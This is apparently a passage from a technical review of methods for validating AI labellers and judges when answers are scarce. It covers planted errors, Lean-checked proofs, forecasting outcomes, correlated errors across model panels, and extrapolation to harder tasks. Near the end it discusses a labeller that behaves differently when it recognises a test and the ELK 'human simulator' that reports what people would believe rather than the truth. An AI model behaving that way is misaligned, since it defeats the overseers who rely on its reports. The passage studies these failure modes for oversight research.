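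The test also needs unaltered copies, because a labeller that objects to everything will find every planted error. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. However, an unaltered copy may have errors of its own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to count mistakes in published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 per paper. An objection to an unaltered paper may therefore be correct, and needs checking. Zubeldia and colleagues checked such objections with a panel of models and some calculation tools. For most of the reviewers, less than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But these figures depend on the panel's judgement, whereas the planted errors do not.

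A labeller should get credit only if it identifies the planted flaw. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B marked 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Counting verdicts alone would have almost doubled its measured success at finding bugs.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can determine whether a proof is valid even when very few people could. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI fully formulated its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean. The problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was one of the most famous in mathematics.

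In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a similar case from a specialist's point of view. Yuen had proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016 and had always meant to return to the stronger one, which OpenAI then proved. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. So a label was available before one of the people best placed to judge the proof had worked through it.

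If a labeller rejects the ordinary written version of a formally checked proof, it has probably made a mistake, provided the written version follows the formal one. But a few famous proofs make a poor test because they are all valid, so a labeller that accepted everything would get full marks.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label a much larger set of written proofs, both right and wrong:

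1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof in numbered steps. Each step had a sentence in ordinary mathematical language and a matching step in Lean. The model got no feedback from Lean, so it could not repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checked the formal steps in order. Every sentence before the first failure counted as correct, and every sentence from there on counted as incorrect.
3. A second model decided whether the failure came from the mathematics or only from the formal code. If the problem was syntax, it had one chance to fix it. For proofs that passed, it checked that the sentences matched the code.

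This required no human labelling and produced 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of which contained an error. The errors occurred naturally, which avoids the main weakness of planting errors.

The "correct" labels seem much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. In a blind audit of 99 proofs from an early version of the collection, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those failures came from the Lean code rather than the mathematics, so the researchers removed the types of error that usually had this cause. Even in the two largest types they kept, which made up about half of the remaining "incorrect" proofs, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. If Claude was right, at least a fifth of the "incorrect" labels could be mistaken.

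This affects how to read the scores on the 200 held-out test proofs. Four leading models labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of them, and in one run all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. Those 26 may be very hard, but some are probably mislabelled. The labels are still informative, since a small model trained on them did better than one trained on human labels in four of five tests, including one in which people had graded the proofs (66.4% against 57.0%).

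People must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, since Lean doesn't check that. If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove each version from the other, as *Turing Agent* (2026) explains. Success shows the two are equivalent, but failure may only mean the program didn't search long enough. Without a trusted version, someone who knows the field has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

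Lean also can't label anything about a proof except its validity. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a well-written formal proof, and had to use human judgement for the answers. It paired drafts that the maintainers of Lean's main library had sent back with the versions they accepted. The six models preferred the accepted version between 63.5% and 80.8% of the time.

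### Later outcomes

Researchers can check some labels by waiting for the outcome. They can ask the labeller which of two experiments will work, record its answer, then run both experiments and compare the answer with the results. This works even if nobody can judge the experiments in advance.

To avoid the wait, researchers often ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions for six models. When asked whether an advance would happen after their training data ended, the models scored between 45.3% and 52.6%, which is close to chance and below the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on these questions, but 79.2% when it had to choose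 the method behind an advance from four options.

GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on yes-or-no questions about events from before its cutoff too, so the yes-or-no result may not show a failure of foresight. It may not have remembered the earlier events. The questions may also be a poor test of scientific judgement, because many of the false ones change a detail of a real finding, and a model can understand a field well without knowing which narrow result someone will publish. For example, one study found that certain compounds strengthened the pain relief from opioids in mice; in the false version, they did not.

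Leakage is a problem for any test that uses past events, because the labeller may have seen the outcome in training. On the four-option questions, GPT-5.4 scored 3.8 points higher on events before its cutoff than on later ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.3 points higher. That suggests some leakage, though the later questions may have been harder. Newer models with later cutoffs also leave fewer questions for a fair test. Of the 6,411 yes-or-no questions, 4,577 were about events before GPT-5.4's cutoff in August 2025, which left about 1,800. The risk of leakage is greater for a labeller that can search the web, since it may find the answer in a news report.

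Recording the labeller's verdicts before anyone knows the outcome prevents leakage completely, but then the developer has to wait for the outcome. If a medical trial takes five years, its result will probably arrive long after the developer has replaced the labeller. Outcomes are therefore most useful when they arrive within weeks or months, as with small machine learning experiments.

Luck limits what any single outcome can show. If one project has a 40% chance of success and another has a 20% chance, the better one succeeds and the other fails 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8), and the reverse happens 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). In the other 56% of cases, both succeed or both fail, so the result doesn't show which was better. A labeller that always picked the better project would therefore be marked right in only 32 of every 44 decisive cases, or 73%. Asking the labeller for probabilities helps,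 because researchers can check whether events it rates at 40% happen about 40% of the time, but this takes many cases.

Outcomes also exist only for things that someone tried. If a funder rejects a proposal, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. A test built from funded projects may be a poor measure of how well a labeller would judge the weaker proposals that funders turn down.

When the real outcome is slow or unclear, researchers tend to use a proxy. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the standing of the journal that published a paper. They reduced 120 management papers to their research question and theory, and asked which of four journal tiers each had appeared in. Random guessing would score 25%. Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members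 scored 41.6%, and a small model trained on 4,479 other papers scored 59.2%.

The small model had clearly learned something about what leading journals publish, but this doesn't show that it recognises good ideas better than the editors do. Acceptance by a journal is a human judgement that also depends on the methods and results, which Gong and colleagues had removed. They describe the tier as a proxy for quality. They also could not rule out leakage, even though all the papers came out after June 2025.

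Citation counts are probably a worse stand-in. Gong and colleagues point out that citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. Handy software can attract more citations than a deeper result, and a bad paper can attract them from its critics. The result of an experiment is a much better reference than citations or journal tier, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which specially trained models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments.

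### Withheld information

A tester can also make a case hard by withholding information that would settle it, such as a document, a measurement or the way the case was built. For example, the tester might write a program that generates medical records in which a drug has no effect, but sicker patients are more likely to receive it. A careless analysis of these records will make the drug look harmful. Anyone who sees only the records and the analysis may be fooled, but the tester knows that the drug has no effect.

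*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) similarly built flaws into 24 models that predict patients' risks, for instance by reversing the effect of a medical condition. A language model had to find the flaw in each risk model from its predictions alone, and it succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each risk model always gave the same result, so the evidence amounts to 24 cases, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals. The planted flaw came first on the language model's list in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so it wasn't succeeding by listing everything it could think of.

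In Mahmud's hardware test, the labels came from a simulator, and the AI labellers had to judge each design by reading it, without running it. On 114 pairs of correct and buggy designs, the 12 models missed 59 bugs and wrongly rejected 325 correct designs. The simulator's labels also needed checking, because in six of the original 120 pairs the "buggy" design was fine and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs that the models had apparently missed.

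*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests labellers on pairs of conversations that GPT-5.5 wrote from a plan the labellers can't see. The plan specifies which conversation should contain a fault, in which turn, and which of seven faults it should be. A labeller has to get all three right. The labels can still be wrong, because a model doesn't always follow its plan. After an automated check had removed many pairs, the researchers reviewed 120 of the rest and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label. These were concentrated among the hardest pairs, so the researchers dropped the hardest 5% of all pairs. That makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the cases for which such a test is most useful.

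A model can also have an advantage when labelling cases it built. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 labellers on conversations it wrote. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude rose from eleventh to third.

The main danger of withholding information is that the answer may become impossible to work out. If a tester hides a patient's blood test and nothing else in the notes reflects its result, even the best labeller can only guess. The tester should check that the visible material is enough, for instance by giving someone plenty of time to work out a few of the answers from it. Even then, the case may be hard only because information is missing. As with the hidden texts in debate experiments, success on such cases is weak evidence that a labeller can judge work that requires more skill than it has.

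### Which labels these sources can reach

| Source | Labels it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Whether an output contains a particular flaw, and where | Natural flaws may be different, and the original may not be sound |
| Machine-checked proofs | Whether a mathematical argument is valid | The formal statement may not say what people meant |
| Later outcomes | Whether a prediction came true or a plan worked | Leakage, delay, luck and poor stand-ins |
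| Withheld information | Facts about a case that the tester measured or constructed | The answer may be impossible to infer from what remains |

Machine-checked proofs give the most reliable labels but cover the narrowest range of work. Planted errors are usually the easiest to produce and work for almost any kind of output. A thorough test of a labeller for research plans might combine planting a design flaw in some plans, simulating data for others, and carrying out a few of the cheapest.

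None of the four can show that a long piece of work outside formal mathematics has no serious errors. A labeller may find every planted flaw in a safety report and still miss a natural one that nobody knows about.

They also can't show whether a rejected project would have succeeded, or whether a policy worked better than an alternative that nobody tried. Effects that take decades to appear will come too late to check any labeller in use today.

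These methods also can't establish how important a piece of research is. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their benchmark partly because these generally lack a clear ground truth. The same applies to whether a plan's benefits justify its risks. A later outcome may show how large the benefits and harms were, but someone still has to decide how much each matters.

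## Estimating accuracy when no answers are available

When a developer has no answer key, no expert who can settle the labels, and no hard cases with known answers, the labellers' own outputs still provide some evidence. If a labeller contradicts itself, or several labellers disagree with one another, at least one label is wrong. Estimating accuracy from agreement is harder, because it requires an assumption about how the labellers' mistakes are related.

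### Consistency tests

In a consistency test, a model answers related questions whose correct answers cannot contradict each other. If its answers do contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such tests for models that outperform people. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

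Researchers tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. The program rated 400,000 positions before and after its own recommended move, which should hardly change the rating. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the two ratings differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.03% of positions. In one of these, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% once Black had made the recommended move. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance of checkmate.

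Researchers can test an AI labeller in several ways:

- Swap the order of two answers. The labeller should still pick the same one.
- Rephrase the question without changing its meaning.
- Negate the question, by asking which answer is worse instead of which is better.
- Compare three answers in pairs. If the labeller prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C.

Suppose a labeller prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the summaries differ in quality, they have a correct order from best to worst. If that order is A, B, C, only the third verdict is wrong. If it is C, B, A, the first two are wrong. The other four orders also make one or two verdicts wrong, so the labeller made at least one mistake.

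Swapping the order of the two answers gives a similar limit. A labeller that changes its choice when the order changes is right once and wrong once. If this happens on a share s of pairs, its accuracy over both orders is at most 1 − s/2. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, so its accuracy could be at most about 82%. It agreed with the JudgeBench labels on 64.5%, so the limit was correct but far too high to use as an estimate.

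Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models as labellers on 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and each labeller compared all 15 pairs in both orders. In the harder version, the same model had written all six answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent labeller in that version, but its two verdicts conflicted on 25% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B was the least consistent, with conflicts on 57%.

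Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was 4.1, so at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Conflicts between orders account for about 3.75 of those changes, so checking for circular preferences revealed few errors that the simpler swap test would have missed.

A failed test proves an error only if the rule behind it holds. A rephrased question may have a slightly different meaning. If two answers are equally good and the labeller has to choose one, switching between them isn't a mistake. Feng and colleagues avoided this second problem by letting labellers declare a tie.

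### Why passing proves little

A labeller that always prefers the longer answer would pass every test in the list above, and so would one that always gives the opposite of the correct verdict.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is an especially weak test of accuracy, because most models will repeat themselves if the randomness in their output is turned down. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human ratings, while the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. Llama, the more consistent model, was also further from the human scores, differing by an average of 28 points out of 100, compared with 19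 for Qwen.

Consistency can still help compare very different models. On 599 questions with known labels, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a model's error rate and the number of changes needed to make its verdicts consistent. But the 13 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models are probably both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation may be much weaker among models of similar ability.

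The link between consistency and accuracy could also disappear if developers start to optimise for consistency. Feng and colleagues had labellers write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced conflicts between verdicts given in the two answer orders by 16%. This may have made the verdicts more accurate, but sticking to bad criteria would also have made them more consistent.

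### What disagreement between labellers proves

Disagreement limits the average accuracy of two labellers, as it did for the EUDAIMONIA annotators. Sometimes the pass rates alone are enough to calculate a limit. Suppose one labeller passes 90 of 100 answers and another passes only 30 of the same answers. They must disagree on at least 60, and one of them is wrong each time they disagree. They have therefore made at least 60 mistakes in 200 judgments, so their average accuracy is at most 70%. A developer who needs both to be right 80% of the time can tell that at least one falls short without reading any of the answers.

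*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes automating this reasoning. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, and a program raises an alarm if no possible answer key would let all the labellers reach it. The alarm doesn't identify the labeller at fault, and labellers that all make the same mistakes never set it off.

### The Dawid and Skene model

To get an estimate instead of a limit, researchers usually use a model from Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true entries. The model assumes that every item has a hidden true label, that each labeller has its own error rates for each true label, and that the labellers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

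The method works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional label for each item, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and use them to estimate each labeller's error rates and how common each label is.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, so that accurate labellers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing.

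The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose passes and fails are equally common, and three labellers' accuracies are currently estimated at 90%, 60% and 60%. The first passes an item and the other two fail it. If the item deserves a pass, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it deserves a fail, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that it deserves a pass is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%.

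It may seem strange that votes alone can reveal accuracy. The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose three labellers mark items that are half passes and half fails. Each is right with the same probability a on both kinds of item, their errors are independent, and every pair agrees 68% of the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68

This simplifies to a(1 − a) = 0.16, which has two solutions, 0.8 and 0.2. Both fit the votes equally well, because three labellers that are right 20% of the time agree just as often as three that are right 80% of the time. Choosing 80% requires assuming that the labellers do better than chance.

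The same approach works when the accuracies differ. If three labellers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the first and second would agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Those three agreement rates are enough to calculate the three accuracies.

### The same votes with shared errors

If the errors are not independent, the 68% no longer points to one answer. Among 1,000 items, three labellers that agree in pairs 68% of the time must be unanimous on 520 and split two to one on the other 480. (Each split contains one agreeing pair out of three, so the average agreement is 520 + 160 = 680 items.) Nothing in these counts shows how many of the unanimous votes are right:

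| How the errors fall | Unanimous votes that are right (of 520) | Majorities that are right (of 480) | Each labeller's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two labellers wrong on the same item | 520 | 480 | 84% |
| Independent errors | 512 | 384 | 80% |
| 100 more unanimous mistakes | 412 | 384 | 70% |
| 200 more unanimous mistakes | 312 | 384 | 60% |

The labellers' votes could be identical in every row. Assuming independence gives an estimate close to the highest possible accuracy, so the true accuracy could be much lower than the estimate but only slightly higher. Three labellers are also too few to test the assumption, because in this case their pairwise agreement already determines how often all three agree. A larger panel gives more voting patterns to check, but a poor fit could result from either shared misconceptions or a mixture of easy and hard items.

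### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven developers share their errors. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For reference, Kohli used the majority label from the 100 people who had labelled each pair.

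Kohli then recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every two models. The average correlation, r, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes, where k is the number of models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel would have nine effective votes if the models' errors were independent (r = 0) and one if their errors were identical (r = 1). At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of models would have only about 2.6 effective votes.

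Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections and on RewardBench, where the models chose between two answers. The last column shows how accurate the majority vote would have been if the models had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently:

| Test set | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
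| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models' errors were independent.

Part of this result could come from the reference labels, because some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority isn't clearly wrong. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. The effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

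Choosing models from different companies helped little. The errors of two models from the same company had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

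The Dawid and Skene method did not solve the problem. Its labels were 70.7% accurate on MNLI, slightly worse than the majority vote, and 89.5% accurate on AlphaNLI, slightly better. Kohli also needed the reference labels to calculate the effective number of votes. Without reference labels, a developer can see that the models agree but not whether their shared answers are correct.

### What remains when errors may be related in any way

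*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* examines how to estimate the true share of items with some property, such as comments that are toxic, from a panel's votes when the panel's errors may be related in any way. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

If the models' votes had nothing to do with whether a comment is toxic, toxic and harmless comments would produce the same pattern of votes. That pattern could match the observed one exactly, whatever the share of toxic comments. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many toxic votes as harmless ones doesn't rule this out, because the two could be equal.

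Evidence from outside the votes can narrow the range. Suppose a labeller flags a share p of all comments. Earlier tests show that it flags at least a share c of toxic comments and clears at least a share d of harmless ones. The true share of toxic comments, t, must then satisfy:

(p + d − 1) / d ≤ t ≤ p / c

The paper applies this method to 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them. If it flags at least 79.5% of toxic responses and labels at least 87.1% of harmless ones as harmless, the true share of toxic responses lies between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in those two rates widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

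Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three. Recording only how many models flagged each response, instead of which ones, nearly doubled the width of the original range, so developers benefit from keeping each model's votes.

The two rates came from responses with true labels, so the method no longer works without answers. Like the corrections described earlier, it needs a sample that someone has checked.

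### Modelling the dependence

Another response is to keep estimating accuracy from the votes alone but include the dependence between votes in the model. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, do this for repeated ratings from a single labeller. They had seven open models decide whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 answers in the easier set, about half of which were correct, ten ratings contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

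A standard model that treats the ten ratings as independent is very inaccurate here. If a labeller accepts the same wrong answer ten times, the model calculates that the answer is almost certainly right. The model underestimated the labeller's total error rate in all 42 combinations of labeller, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the false-accept rate never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

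Zhang and Martinez instead let each answer have its own probability of acceptance. The labeller might accept one wrong answer 95% of the time and another only 5%. They model these probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and one extra parameter sets how strongly ratings of the same answer are correlated. On the easier set, the new intervals contained the false-accept rate in 19 of 21 cases.

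The drawback of this improvement was that the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average. An interval from 10% to 63%, for instance, may well contain the true false-accept rate, but few developers could base a decision on it.

The method also assumes that the labeller accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, that the strength of the dependence is the same for both, and that the beta distribution describes the probabilities reasonably well. Each answer generally needs at least five ratings. On the harder set, the intervals contained the false-accept rate in only 12 of 21 cases. Most of the failures occurred when the labeller had no reference answer and accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. In those cases, the method ranked the answers worse than chance, and the problem could not be detected from the ratings alone.

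The method also can't help with a labeller that always repeats itself. Ten identical ratings contain no more information than one, and one rating per answer isn't enough to separate the labeller's error rates from the share of answers that are right. Even when the labeller doesn't always repeat itself, strong dependence between ratings can bias the estimate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 between ratings and a true total error rate of 25%, the estimate was about 19 points too low. Zhang and Martinez measured correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on the easier set, so this is a realistic problem.

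The model covers one labeller's repeated ratings, not a panel. Anyone modelling a panel would need a similar assumption about how different labellers share errors, and could not confirm it from the votes alone.

### Rejecting labellers and choosing items for experts

Suppose a developer needs a labeller that is right on at least 90% of pairs. If swapping the order of the two items changes the labeller's choice on more than 20% of pairs, the developer can reject it without any true labels. If swapping changes its choice on only 5%, its accuracy could be as high as 97.5% or far below 90%, so the developer still needs to test it against known answers.

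Contradictions can also show where to use an expert's time. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries produced a circular preference. Because each article had 56 such sets, between a third and a half of the articles still had at least one. But on one article, Mistral Small's preferences were circular in 30% of the sets, more than the 25% expected from random choices. Gupta and Kumar suggest sending articles like this to people. They also tried removing the circles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

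Disagreement within a panel is useful for the same purpose. In Kohli's MNLI test, at least one of the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and these items included about 251 of the majority vote's 280 mistakes. Experts who reviewed all 681 could correct about 90% of the mistakes, but they would have to read 68% of the test. Starting with the closest votes would probably find mistakes faster.

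The other 29 mistakes were on items where all nine models agreed, so experts would also need to check a random sample of those items, as they would when re-checking an answer key.

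## Extending a validation to tasks no one can judge

Suppose a developer wants an AI labeller to decide whether code from another model is safe to run. Specialists can review programs of a few hundred lines, and the labeller labels 95% of those correctly. The developer then uses it on a million lines of very complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives such code as an example of work that people won't be able to supervise reliably.

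The developer is assuming that because the labeller was accurate where people could check it, it is accurate where they can't. Every method described so far needs this inference once the work goes beyond what its reference standard covers. The inference is sound only if:

- the checked items resemble the unchecked ones in whatever causes the labeller's errors;
- the labeller arrives at its labels in the same way on both;
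- the labeller doesn't label differently when it can recognise a test;
- the labeller's errors stay as they were once developers train a model to score well with it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Researchers can partly test each one, but only on tasks with known answers.

### Error rates that change with the item

A labeller's error rates can change a lot even within one kind of task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes an earlier analysis of three labellers that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The labellers recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only 18%, 36% and 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs probably involve harder tasks, but anyone who had validated these labellers on short runs would have greatly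 overestimated the share of successes they recognised in long ones.

Ameur and colleagues work out how far this throws off a corrected pass rate. Suppose that in validation the labeller passes a share s of right outputs and catches a share c of wrong ones. On a new agent's outputs the shares are s′ and c′, and a share t of those outputs is really right. Correcting the new agent's pass rate with the old error rates then gives an estimate that is off by:

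bias = [t(s′ − s) + (1 − t)(c − c′)] / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a labeller passes 80% of right outputs and catches 90% of wrong ones on short runs. On long runs it still catches 90% of wrong outputs but passes only 40% of right ones. If an agent produces only long runs and succeeds on 60% of them, correcting its score with the short-run rates gives a bias of 0.6 × (−0.4) / 0.7, or −34 points, and a success rate of 26%. A worse agent that produces only short runs and succeeds on 40% of them is correctly scored at 40%, so it ranks higher. The labeller makes the same mistakes on the same kind of run whichever agent produced it, so the ranking is wrong only because the agents produce runs of different lengths.

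On a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, correcting with a single pair of error rates never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts. Having people label a random sample of the runs reduced the largest bias from 24.5 points to less than 0.3. But this requires people who can label any run in the sample, so it can't be used for tasks that no one can judge.

Without such people, we can only give a range for the success rate. In one of Ameur's examples, 20% of an agent's runs were of a kind that nobody had checked, and successes among the rest made up 44.5% of all runs. The success rate was therefore between 44.5% and 64.5%, depending on how many of the unchecked runs succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%, while extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is below the range. If nobody can check any of the runs, the range is 0% to 100%.

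People are poor at telling which items are hard for AI, which makes it difficult for a developer to validate on items almost as hard as the ones that matter. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of models to estimate how hard questions in six datasets were for AI, then compared these estimates with measures such as school year, expert ratings and answer length. Most of the correlations were close to zero, and the highest was 0.56. The paper's own measure is better, but it depends on knowing which answers were right, so it can't rank tasks that no one can judge.

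### Experiments that train on easy items

Researchers can test the inference by training a model on easy items and measuring its accuracy on hard ones whose answers they know. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported that easy training data gave 70% to 100% of the improvement from hard training data, but that the benefit may shrink when the gap in difficulty is large. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to labellers by training an evaluator on problems people can mark, then using it to supervise answers to harder ones. According to Kordi and colleagues, that work found that evaluators could generalise to harder problems even when models that produce answers did not.

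Later results are less favourable. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the other nine. The benefit of training shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than with no extra training. The models answered questions rather than judging answers, so the results may be too pessimistic for labellers.

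Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested labellers by training reward models on one dataset of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, using labels from a smaller model, and then trying them on other datasets about the same quality. On new items from the training dataset, the reward models were on average only 1.0 points less accurate than models trained on that dataset's human labels. On the other datasets, they were 6.4 points less accurate than models trained on those datasets' own human labels. About 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from the smaller model's labels, and the rest would have remained if the reward models had been trained on the original dataset's human labels. So a labeller can lose accuracy just because the items come from a different dataset, and a test on held-out items from the original dataset would not show this.

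### Extrapolating from three levels of difficulty

If accuracy falls as items get harder, it is tempting to draw a curve through the measured levels and extend it. Suppose researchers have true labels for the first three of five levels, and the labeller is right on 95%, 90% and 84% of them. These two curves both fit perfectly:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy levels off | 95% | 90% | 84% | 79% | 77% |
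| Accuracy collapses | 95% | 90% | 84% | 73% | 53% |

Both come from the same formula, where x is the level:

accuracy = 99 − 3.5x − 0.5x² + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The last term is zero at levels 1, 2 and 3, so the curve fits the measurements for any value of k. The first row uses k = 1/3 and the second uses k = −2/3. They differ by 24 points at level 5. If there are only two possible labels, 53% is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

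Accuracy might level off if the labeller can rely on something that stays easy to check, such as whether the code passes its tests. It might collapse if the labeller can't follow code beyond a certain size. Krumdick and colleagues found something like this when labellers judged questions they couldn't answer themselves.

Testing more items at the first three levels wouldn't help, because the two curves are identical there. A few hundred true labels at level 4 would probably tell them apart, but level 5 would remain as uncertain as before, because a term that is zero at the first four levels could still change the curve at level 5.

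Knowing why the errors increase would help much more. Suppose the labeller checks an argument step by step, gets each step right 99% of the time, and has to get every step right to judge the argument correctly. It would be right on 95% of arguments with 5 steps, 90% with 10 and 84% with 17, which matches the measurements. It would then be right on about 67% of arguments with 40 steps. This prediction still assumes that harder arguments are only longer, with steps that are no harder to check.

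### Two labellers that easy items cannot separate

A labeller can also get every checked item right for the wrong reason. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see the vault only through a camera. A model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, so it presumably has information about whether a thief has tampered with the camera. The researchers want to train a "reporter" to answer questions using this information, but they can train it only on cases where people can tell what happened.

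Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. The "direct translator" reports what the model's information implies about the diamond. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would conclude. An AI labeller that learned from human labels could similarly be reporting the truth or predicting what people would say:

| Case | Truth | What a person concludes | Labeller that reports the truth | Labeller that predicts the person |
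|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera an old picture | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| A faulty camera shows an empty pedestal | Safe | Stolen | Safe | Stolen |

People judge the top two cases correctly, so both labellers give the same answers. Both will score 100% on a test made only of such cases, however many items it has. A developer who thought the two labellers equally likely before the test has no reason to change that opinion after seeing a perfect score.

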